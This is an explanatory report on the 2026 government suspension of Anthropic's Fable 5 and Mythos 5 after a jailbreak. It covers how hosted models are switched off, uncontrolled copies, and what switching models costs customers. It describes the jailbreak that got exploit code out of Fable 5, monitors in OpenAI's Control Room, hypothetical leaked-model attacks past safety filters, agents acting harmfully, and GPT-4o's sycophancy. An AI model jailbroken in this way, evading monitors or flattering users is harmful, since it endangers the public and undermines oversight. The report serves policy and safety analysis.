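On 12 June 2026 the government barred foreign nationals from using two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone. The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. On 14 June a group led by Stamos published an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. The security news site SC Media gave its title as "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that more than 40 people had signed by that evening, including the computer scientist Paul Vixie and the heads of several security companies. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number at nearly 150 by 16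 June.

Their objection applies to more than these two models. In general form, it runs:

1. The ability that makes a model dangerous often makes it useful for protection too. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers break in, and can help defenders repair the flaws first.
2. If other models have much the same ability, withdrawing one takes little from attackers, who can use another. Defenders lose more, because they obey the rules about which tools they may use.
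3. If the order rests on no published standard, the provider cannot tell what to repair, and customers cannot tell which model will go next. Some customers will move to suppliers that the order cannot reach.

An improvised withdrawal can therefore leave the public less safe, even when the worry behind it was reasonable.

The signatories wrote that models of the Mythos class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They said the jailbreak only let users review code for security, which they did not consider an offensive ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi could do similar work. This argument is more convincing for Fable 5, the public version with extra safeguards, than for Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions and went only to selected users. Stamos himself thought Mythos was almost certainly the best model available for finding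 bugs.

The loss to defenders is real but hard to measure. Krikorian (2026) reports in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release after an early version of Mythos found them. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and many of the letter's signatories work in security companies, so they knew the tools well but also had an interest in getting them back. But he also reports that by late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects, of which developers had patched 97. With a backlog that long, a few weeks without the model might not have delayed many repairs, though defenders also use such models to detect attacks.

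Stamos expected companies, especially outside the United States, to keep an open-weight model as a backup because they could no longer rely on American providers. Such backups would make the next withdrawal less disruptive and would also move some work to models that no provider can withdraw.

Stamos said the order was worse than an FAA grounding because Boeing knows why the FAA has grounded its aircraft and what it must do to get the aircraft flying again. His description is slightly too favourable to the FAA, whose 2019 order named no defect and set no end date. But the comparison is fair on procedure, because the FAA's order rested on a published statute and could be challenged in court.

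Neither Stamos nor Krikorian rules out withdrawals. Krikorian wants a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check. The open letter called for rules based on scientific evaluation, and for providers to have time to fix a problem. The request for time is the hardest to meet in an emergency. In O'Brien and colleagues' story, the security team shut the model down before it knew the cause, so nobody could have repaired it yet.

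### Five questions behind the disagreement

Much of the dispute comes down to five questions, whose answers may differ from one model to another:

- Reach: can an order stop every copy of the model, or will published, stolen or foreign copies keep running?
- Substitutes: is there another model that can do the work, has enough spare capacity and does not share the flaw?
- Authority: who may order a withdrawal, under what rules, and would they accept the blame for the disruption?
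- Ability to pause: can dependent work stop safely, in the way that aircraft already in the air could land?
- Evidence: how strong must the case against a model be before somebody withdraws it, and what must the provider show to bring it back?

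## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the fullest real test of these questions. Anthropic had released both models only three days before the government's order of 12 June. The company disabled them within five hours of receiving the order and restored them on 1 July. The episode is good evidence that a government can get a hosted model switched off quickly, but weak evidence about what happens to organisations that rely on one, because hardly anyone had had time to rely on these two.

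### The release on 9 June

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block or reroute requests they classify as dangerous. If a user asked about certain cybersecurity or biology topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers can use them. About 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme in early June, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

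Customers could also get Fable 5 through other companies. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, advertised it for complex work that could run for long periods without human intervention. GitHub (2026) added it to Copilot, its coding assistant, though a company's administrator had to switch it on before staff could use it.

The government knew the release was coming. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had notified officials of the launch date several times and they had not objected.

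Relations between Anthropic and the government were nevertheless poor. In March the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the two failed to agree on limits to the military's use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic had also given about 50 organisations access to Mythos beyond those on a list that officials had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report for this. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

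### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells its models. Its researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also brought it up with White House officials during a call about another subject, and they sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading company's models, not only Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

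Jassy may have been prompted to raise it. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the new model.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about much of what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat to national security. Anthropic did not take the models down.

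At 5:21 pm Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. Without a licence, Anthropic could not let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Commerce did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed to reporters that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

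Americans lost access to both models even though Lutnick had not forbidden them to use either. This was because of a rule on "deemed exports". The law firm Steptoe explains that under this rule, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking users abroad. It would have had to know the nationality of everyone using the models. It had no reliable way to check, and no time to build one because the order took effect immediately.

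Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension at 8:50 pm. At 9:26 pm AWS announced that it was revoking access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to a copy of its notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). By about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable 5.

A similar order would probably have the same effect. *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, an investment newsletter from Weiss Ratings, found no public evidence that Anthropic had since built a nationality check.

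### Two accounts of the cause

David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, gave the government's side in a post on X on 13 June, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that a partner both sides trusted had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the full abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls when Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak.

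Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, because the company had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He argued that if Mythos was a cyberweapon, a way for the public to operate it could hardly be minor. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* quotes him as saying that the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

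In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the finding was narrow and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" on such grounds, and said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

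*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large stake in the result. But Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. The government has published no evidence. Anthropic's first statement made the finding sound milder than it was, because it did not mention the exploit code, which the company acknowledged only on 30 June.

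Semafor reported a more alarming reason, that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. This would justify a much faster response. According to Nolan, though, Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the two sides were probably judging different things. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced, which weaker models could match, while the administration seems to have looked at the capabilities the safeguards were blocking. An official told Axios that other companies' models posed no such threat, since none surpassed the level Mythos had set. On that view, a minor jailbreak matters because a worse one may follow, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find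 one that worked across a wide range of tasks. The weakness of this argument is that it applied equally on 9 June, when the government let the release go ahead.

Sacks was right that Anthropic declined to withdraw the model when asked. His claim that the company refused to fix it is less convincing if it really had only 90 minutes, because the repair that the government eventually accepted took more than two weeks, including negotiations.

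Some observers suspected that the order was revenge for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied this. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not help dispel the suspicion when he celebrated having dropped Anthropic, posting that Sunday, "Every passing day proves why that was the right move" (Fortune, 2026). Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or came from extreme caution about national security, and no public evidence settles the question.

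### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without agreement. The talks later resumed, and Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, met Lutnick. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that Amodei stayed largely out of them, which reduced friction.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return, but only for organisations named in an annex to his letter and for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although Mythos 5 is the version with fewer safeguards. Officials could vet a list of named organisations but not everyone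 with a Claude account.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier to block the reported jailbreak. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), from the Japanese technology company Classmethod, describes a trial of the model on Amazon's platform on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back more slowly, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

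Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to Lutnick's conditions, which were to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

Anthropic published a longer list of commitments, some of which extended work it was already doing:

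- Before broadly releasing a model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards it builds in response, and pass on its reports about attackers before publishing them.
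- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other providers on a common, voluntary standard for security and evaluation, which came with a proposed scheme for scoring how serious a jailbreak is.

The government thus got much more than a repair, and most of what it got concerns models Anthropic has not yet released. Neither Axios nor Wingrove and Metz could find out exactly what persuaded Lutnick to relent on 26 June, so another provider in the same position would have had little to copy.

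### What users experienced

Many people learned of the suspension by email. In *Fable 5 and the Friday Night Shutdown*, the blogger letsgetspatial describes finding the message on Saturday morning. In Anthropic's own products, new sessions switched to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8. Software that requested Fable 5 by name got an error, according to Claude Marketplaces, a small site that follows Claude products. Every other Claude model stayed available, as GitHub told Copilot customers when it removed Fable 5.

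Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products responded to the loss in different ways. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, moved customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) lists Notion's incident as lasting 18 days and 19 hours. Netlify, a web-hosting company, warned that requests to Fable 5 through its service were failing. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows that Netlify marked the incident as resolved two days later, more than two weeks before the model returned.

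Reports of serious harm are hard to find. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, but three days was too short a time for them to come to depend on it. European politicians worried more about future suspensions. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, the former French prime minister, warned that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it.

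Some users also complained that the restored model now blocked basic biology questions and more of their coding work, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier stopped more harmless requests and said it would refine it.

### The suspension and the MAX grounding compared

| | 737 MAX, 2019 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in service | Nearly two years | Three days |
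| Known harm | 346 deaths | None made public |
| Who stopped it | Dozens of national regulators, and some airlines | One US department, then the provider |
| Stated reasons | A published order | An unpublished letter without details |
| Time from the alarm to the shutdown | Three days in the US | About a day |
| Exemptions | Flights already in the air, repair and test flights | None until 26 June |
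| Main substitutes | Older 737s and other types | Opus 4.8 and rival companies' models |
| Time out of service | 20 months in the US | 19 days |

One letter to Anthropic led to the withdrawal of both models worldwide, while grounding the MAX worldwide had taken eight days and dozens of decisions. This strongly supports the view that a hosted model is easier to ground than an aircraft, although the withdrawal was worldwide partly by accident. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans would have kept both models and the order would have been a ban on foreign use. By contrast, the FAA defined its order by airline and airspace, so everyone could tell which flights it covered.

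The FAA's order was also better designed because it made exceptions for landings and test flights. Lutnick's letter cut off Anthropic's foreign employees along with everyone else, and they did not regain Mythos 5 until 26 June, although some of them presumably had to work on the repair. Neither Anthropic's statement nor the AWS notice offered customers time to finish tasks already running, which might have mattered for a model that AWS had advertised for long unattended jobs.

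During the 737 MAX grounding, Southwest could safely fall back on its older 737s. Opus 4.8 was the fallback for Fable 5, but if Anthropic's tests are right, it could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report and write the exploit code. In that case, the shutdown moved users to another model with the same supposedly dangerous ability. If the government was actually concerned about Mythos's greater ability, Opus 4.8 was a sensible fallback. The value of the shutdown therefore depends on which danger the order was meant to address, and the letter did not specify one.

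Both manufacturers defended their products, but Boeing recommended suspending the world fleet, while Anthropic complied under protest. Anthropic also seems to have suffered far less financially. The grounding cost Boeing tens of billions of dollars. In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that Anthropic's annualised revenue would be about $93 billion in May 2027, the same estimate as before the order. The main change in the forecast was a higher risk of a long delay to Anthropic's stock-market listing, but the company priced its shares on 18 November, earlier than FutureSearch had expected.

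### How little rested on Fable 5

The quiet fortnight does not show that organisations can cope easily with losing an important model. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) points out that the immediate impact was limited because the model had been in service for only three days. Even in those three days, it did not reach everyone. GitHub was still introducing it gradually, and some of Amazon's own employees complained that they had never had a chance to try it.

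Information Matters (2026) argues, by contrast, that people had built workflows on Fable 5 within days, encouraged by a promotion that gave it to subscribers at no extra cost. Some no doubt had, but most of what they had built by that Friday replaced something that had worked at the start of the week, so they could go back to it. Users of an entrenched model may no longer have that option.

The suspension went smoothly in large part because the order did not cover Opus 4.8. Losing that model would have been a harder test, since Stamos expected its sudden disappearance to cause outages around the world. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share sale that the government could take similar action again. The next order could affect a model that has been in use for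 a year.

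## How a model is switched off, and which copies stay out of reach

If the next order covers an older model, the provider will probably switch it off the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5, by refusing every request that names it. Within hours, this can stop every copy that the provider and its partners run, but it has no effect on copies that anyone else holds.

### What happens when a provider refuses requests

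The provider's servers use the model name in each request to choose which weights to run. To disable the model, the provider stops accepting that name. Nobody has to delete the weights or turn off a machine, and the same servers can keep running other models.

The programmer Willison (2026) timed the cut-off on 12 June with a script that sent the word "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute. The model replied normally just before 9:58 pm Eastern time. A minute later, the same request returned a 404 ("not found") error with a message recommending Opus 4.8. Anthropic had received the government's letter more than four and a half hours earlier. Because the cut-off happened between one request and the next, Anthropic presumably spent most of those hours deciding how to comply.

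Whether customers notice a model's withdrawal depends partly on how their software names the model. Some names refer to one fixed version, while others are aliases, such as "opus", which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. A Japanese blog post, *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, explains both kinds using the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Software that uses an alias can move to another model without anyone rewriting it, but its owners then can't be sure which model is answering. Claude Code can also try a series of fallback models if the first is overloaded or unavailable.

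Companies that resell a model have to act as well. Amazon controlled access to Fable 5 on its own cloud platform, so Anthropic had to ask it to revoke that access, as the notice copied by IsDown shows. Other companies only passed requests along. GitLab's *Duo* (2026), an incident record from a company that makes programming tools, reports that Fable 5 stayed on the menu in GitLab's chat tool after Anthropic disabled it, and everyone who selected it got an error. GitLab's engineers fixed this by removing the model, and users had to choose another one by hand. Netlify posted its warning about six and a half hours after Willison's access ended, according to the times listed by Pingoru. These delays did not keep the model running, but they left customers with errors and no explanation.

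A reseller can also withdraw a model from its own customers while everyone else keeps access. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* announces such a withdrawal, which the company attributed to a usage-policy matter with Anthropic. LLM Gateway had been getting the model both directly from Anthropic and through Amazon, so it had to close both routes.

### Agents in the middle of a task

An agent is an AI model that works through a long task by itself, using software, reading the results and choosing the next step. Fable 5 could spend several days on one task and delegate parts of it to sub-agents, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. Each step needs at least one new request, so the agent and its sub-agents stop mid-task when the provider starts refusing requests. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that sessions already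 running in June began to fail.

The effect of stopping an agent partway through a task depends on the task. An agent drafting a report leaves an unfinished draft, but one moving customer records between two databases might leave some records in both and others in neither. Any program it had already started could also keep running with nothing checking the results.

When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX in 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. The nearest equivalent for AI agents would be a short period in which the provider accepted no new tasks but let existing ones reach a safe stopping point. Each agent would finish or undo its current change, start no more sub-agents, save its work and leave notes for the fallback model or person taking over. The provider would also need to set a deadline, perhaps a few hours, because an agent has no fuel limit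 to force it to stop and can keep running for as long as somebody pays for it.

Whether to allow this period depends on why the provider is withdrawing the model. If the provider is worried that outsiders might misuse it, as in June, giving known customers a couple of extra hours adds little risk. If the model itself has started doing things its users did not ask for, those hours could be the most dangerous part of the withdrawal, and the suspect model would be writing the handover notes. In that case the provider should stop the agents at once and leave the repairs to engineers or another model. This is practical only if the customer's software has kept its own record of each step.

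Customers did get some time on 12 June, largely by accident. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that Anthropic's status page announced the suspension at 8:50 pm. Willison could still use Fable 5 more than an hour later. But neither notice gave a cut-off time, so customers who saw one could not have known whether they had time to finish anything.

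### Measures short of withdrawal

A provider can often reduce the danger without taking the whole model away. O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible measures into five groups, and providers already use something from each:

- Limits on who may use the model. The provider blocks particular users, or admits only those on an approved list. At the start of July 2026, Mythos 5 was open to roughly 100 approved American organisations, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026).
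- Limits on how much they may use it. The provider caps the number of prompts, outputs, users or applications. In July, Anthropic cut its regular usage limits by a third and let some subscribers spend only half of what remained on Fable 5, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*.
- Limits on what the model can do. The provider filters its answers, shortens the text it can handle at once, or restricts how far it can act alone. The safety classifiers that Anthropic uses on Fable 5 are an example. They now send blocked biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5, and they also check files and web pages that the model reads.
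- Limits on what customers may use it for. The provider bans high-stakes applications, for example, or cuts the model off from tools such as a web browser. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped customers from running other companies' agent tools on a Claude subscription. They could still do so if they paid for each use.
- Shutdown. The provider removes the model from the market, cuts power to the machines running it, or destroys it. It may also promise not to bring the model back until an independent reviewer approves. The June suspension was a removal from the market, with a government department deciding when it could end.

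Anthropic imposed the usage caps and the subscription rule because of cost and demand, not safety, but they show that a provider can tighten such limits for a very large number of customers at short notice.

A hypothetical case in O'Brien and colleagues' paper shows when a partial measure might be enough. A company raises the number of prompts that customers may send each hour, which makes it practical for the first time to run agents continuously. Journalists then discover that some of these agents are helping to destabilise a small country's government, and others turn out to be stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in fields such as energy and emergency services. This works because the harm came from agents running continuously, and the limit stops them a few minutes into each hour. The limit stays in place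 for several months while the company identifies the culprits and adds other restrictions.

Partial measures work only if the provider can tell users or requests apart. In June, Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so everyone lost access to both models. A provider that wants to keep hospitals connected during an emergency will need to know beforehand which of its customers are hospitals.

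### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI has already withdrawn a faulty version of a model from hundreds of millions of people, though that version was only a few days old. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users too much and, as OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions.

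OpenAI thought several changes had together caused this. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Automated tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

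By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, which reduced the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would be finished for paying users later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the number of people using ChatGPT each week as about 500 million.

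The rollback resembled the A320 order of 2025, under which airlines reloaded earlier software. Users did not have to choose another model or change anything. The rollback was easy because the earlier version had been in service until a few days before, and hardly anyone could have built much on the new one. OpenAI could not have done the same if every version for a year had had the flaw.

A provider can stop a model almost instantly by refusing requests, but replacing the faulty version took OpenAI a day, even with a suitable version ready, because it had to move hundreds of millions of people without breaking the service.

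### OpenAI's 35-second switch

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a much faster system, which can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. The system covers the company's research, including training, testing and data processing, but not the models that serve the public.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), describes how OpenAI can stop a training job. Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alarm or pause the job directly. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running that model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores recent permissions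 instead of checking afresh at every request. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs it covers lose their permission until it is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. This is sensible for research, where a false alarm wastes some computing time. The choice is harder for a public service, because a fault in the switch would cut off every customer at once, including those using the model for urgent work.

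According to 凤凰网's summary of its announcement, OpenAI runs its public services on a separate, more centralised system and can already take a deployed model down. The 35 seconds therefore can't be taken as the time needed to withdraw a model from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, also treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with different safeguards. Even so, the design would suit a public model in one respect, because it can stop a single job and leave the others running. A provider would want this if one customer's agents were causing the trouble.

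### Copies the switch does not reach

All these controls work because requests pass through servers run by the provider or a partner. Requests to an open-weight model don't have to. The developer can take down the download page, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them. Nobody has a list of these users, whereas the FAA could name all 59 operators of the MAX in 2019. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) calls open models "largely uncontrollable once released" and notes that attackers can also remove their built-in safeguards. The developer therefore loses most of the partial measures as well as the ability to switch the model off.

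A government could still reach some of these copies. Large models need expensive chips, so many people use an open-weight model through a hosting company, which a government can order to stop offering it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins find it easy to imagine a ban on open models developed in the United States or running on American servers. O'Brien and colleagues note that companies supplying computing power may have unusual leverage over a shutdown. A ban would probably stop most ordinary businesses from using the models. It would be much less effective against people who have their own chips or use a host abroad, and these may include the users a government is most worried about.

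Copies of closed models can also be outside the provider's direct control. If a provider lets a partner or customer run the weights on its own machines, it has to rely on that company to turn the model off. Amazon did so on the evening it was asked. O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on this in advance, by having partners adopt the same shutdown procedures and by writing the right to restrict a model into contracts. If the machine has no internet connection, somebody at the customer's site will have to turn the model off.

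Thieves would not cooperate. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, the weights of one company's best model leak, and people use the leaked model to work out attacks on a second company's hosted model. The attacks get past the hosted model's filters faster than engineers can repair the filters, and it starts giving out dangerous information, including a process for making airborne rabies. The first company can't switch off the leaked copies, so the second has to withdraw its own model completely. It considers keeping access for approved customers but decides that attackers could break into their accounts. It brings the model back after using a copy of the leaked one to train better defences. The leaked model stays in circulation throughout.

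A model's abilities can also outlast the model through distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. Switching off the original prevents anyone from collecting more answers, but the second model has its own weights and keeps running. It may have learned some of the original's dangerous abilities, and possibly some of its flaws, without the original's safeguards.

How much these copies matter depends on what is wrong with the withdrawn model. If the model has a fault of its own, such as the flattery in GPT-4o, refusing requests to it removes the fault from use almost entirely, and other models make little difference. If the problem is a dangerous ability, the withdrawal helps only until a model outside anyone's control has the same ability. The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months, so a withdrawal as long as the MAX's twenty-month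 grounding would probably outlast the lead. For particular tasks there may be no lead, as Anthropic found when it tested Kimi K2.7 on the flaws in Amazon's report.

After the June suspension, the Chinese developer MiniMax advertised its open-weight model M3 as one that nobody could switch off centrally, according to The State of AI.

### Timing the switch

Providers could settle much of the uncertainty about hosted models by running shutdown drills. O'Brien and colleagues want staff to train for the most likely and most serious emergencies, and compare a model shutdown with the emergency stops used in nuclear power, finance and lifts. In a timed drill, a provider would warn the users of a little-used model that it would be withdrawn at some point during the week, then withdraw it without telling its own engineers or resellers the time in advance. It would then measure how long the model kept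 responding through each route, including every cloud platform. It should also count how many agents stopped safely and check whether the fallback model could handle the extra requests. A second drill could test whether the provider can cut off most users while keeping approved users connected.

A law could require such drills. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, American lawmakers were working to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August 2026. For open-weight models, it would be more useful to survey hosting companies to find out how much of the models' use runs on servers that a government could order to stop.

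## Whether users have another model to turn to

When a provider switches off a model, its customers still have work to do. In 2019 most airlines could turn to older aircraft. Customers who lose a single AI model also seem mostly able to turn to another, contrary to the pessimistic argument that they would have no alternative. That argument is much stronger if a large provider closes altogether, or if the other models have the same flaw.

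### How many suppliers businesses have

Anthropic and OpenAI receive most of what businesses spend on calling AI models from their own software. The report *2026* (2026), from the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, puts Anthropic's share at 55% (up from 40% a year earlier), OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. Open-weight models account for 4% of the spending but 19% of the usage.

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and a rival firm, a16z, has invested in OpenAI. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reported in January on a16z's survey of 100 very large companies, in which OpenAI led with about 56% of their spending. The two firms' reports cover different customers at different times, so both may be right. In both, one company receives more than half of the spending.

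Many businesses nevertheless pay more than one provider. Ramp, a corporate-card company, tracks spending at more than 50,000 American businesses (VentureBeat, *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*, 2026). *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), by Ramp's economist Kharazian, reports that 44.8% of them paid Anthropic in October and 40.6% paid OpenAI, while 56.8% paid for any AI at all. At least 28.6% must have paid both, which is about half of the businesses buying AI. In January only 16% did, and a year before that 8% (Ramp, *Anthropic's breakout month*, 2026). In the a16z survey of large companies, 81% were using or testing at least three families of models.

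A second supplier is not necessarily a fallback, however. Ramp describes companies where the engineers prefer one model and the sales team another, and the company pays for both. If the engineers' model becomes unavailable, the company already has a contract with another provider, but the engineers' software may never have used that provider's model. More than 70% of the organisations in Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, a report from a company that monitors software, use three or more models, but several of those may come from the same provider.

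### What a switch involves

A company can change the model's name in its program in a minute, but the new model may then reject a setting that the old one accepted, respond wrongly to a prompt that programmers tuned for the old one, or call the company's other software in the wrong format. Somebody has to test its answers. If the model comes from a new supplier, the company's lawyers and security staff also have to approve it, including the supplier's terms for handling customers' data and the country where it handles that data.

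The best evidence on how much work switching models takes comes from planned retirements, when a provider announces in advance that it will close an old model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, collected 3,933 changes to public code that matched the retirement of a model or service by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The median change added six lines for software that only sends prompts. The median was 63 lines for agents, 155 for software that looks up documents for the model to read, and 693 for software whose owner had further trained the old model on their own data, because that training does not carry over to a new model.

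Switching models usually took little work, but people did it late. Kim estimates that 82% of the genuine moves came after the model had shut down. Only 9% of these late moves came within a week of the shutdown, and 27% within a month. Some software failed without anyone noticing, including a program for identifying dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Longer notice helped a great deal. Only about 13% of the moves were late when OpenAI gave a year's warning, but an emergency withdrawal would give users no warning.

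These figures probably overstate the damage to working businesses, because fewer than half of the late changes repaired software in active use, and much public code belongs to hobbyists. But popular projects were updated no more promptly than obscure ones. Only 3% of the changes were in software that already sent its requests through a layer designed to make models interchangeable, and the owners of that software were about as late as everyone else.

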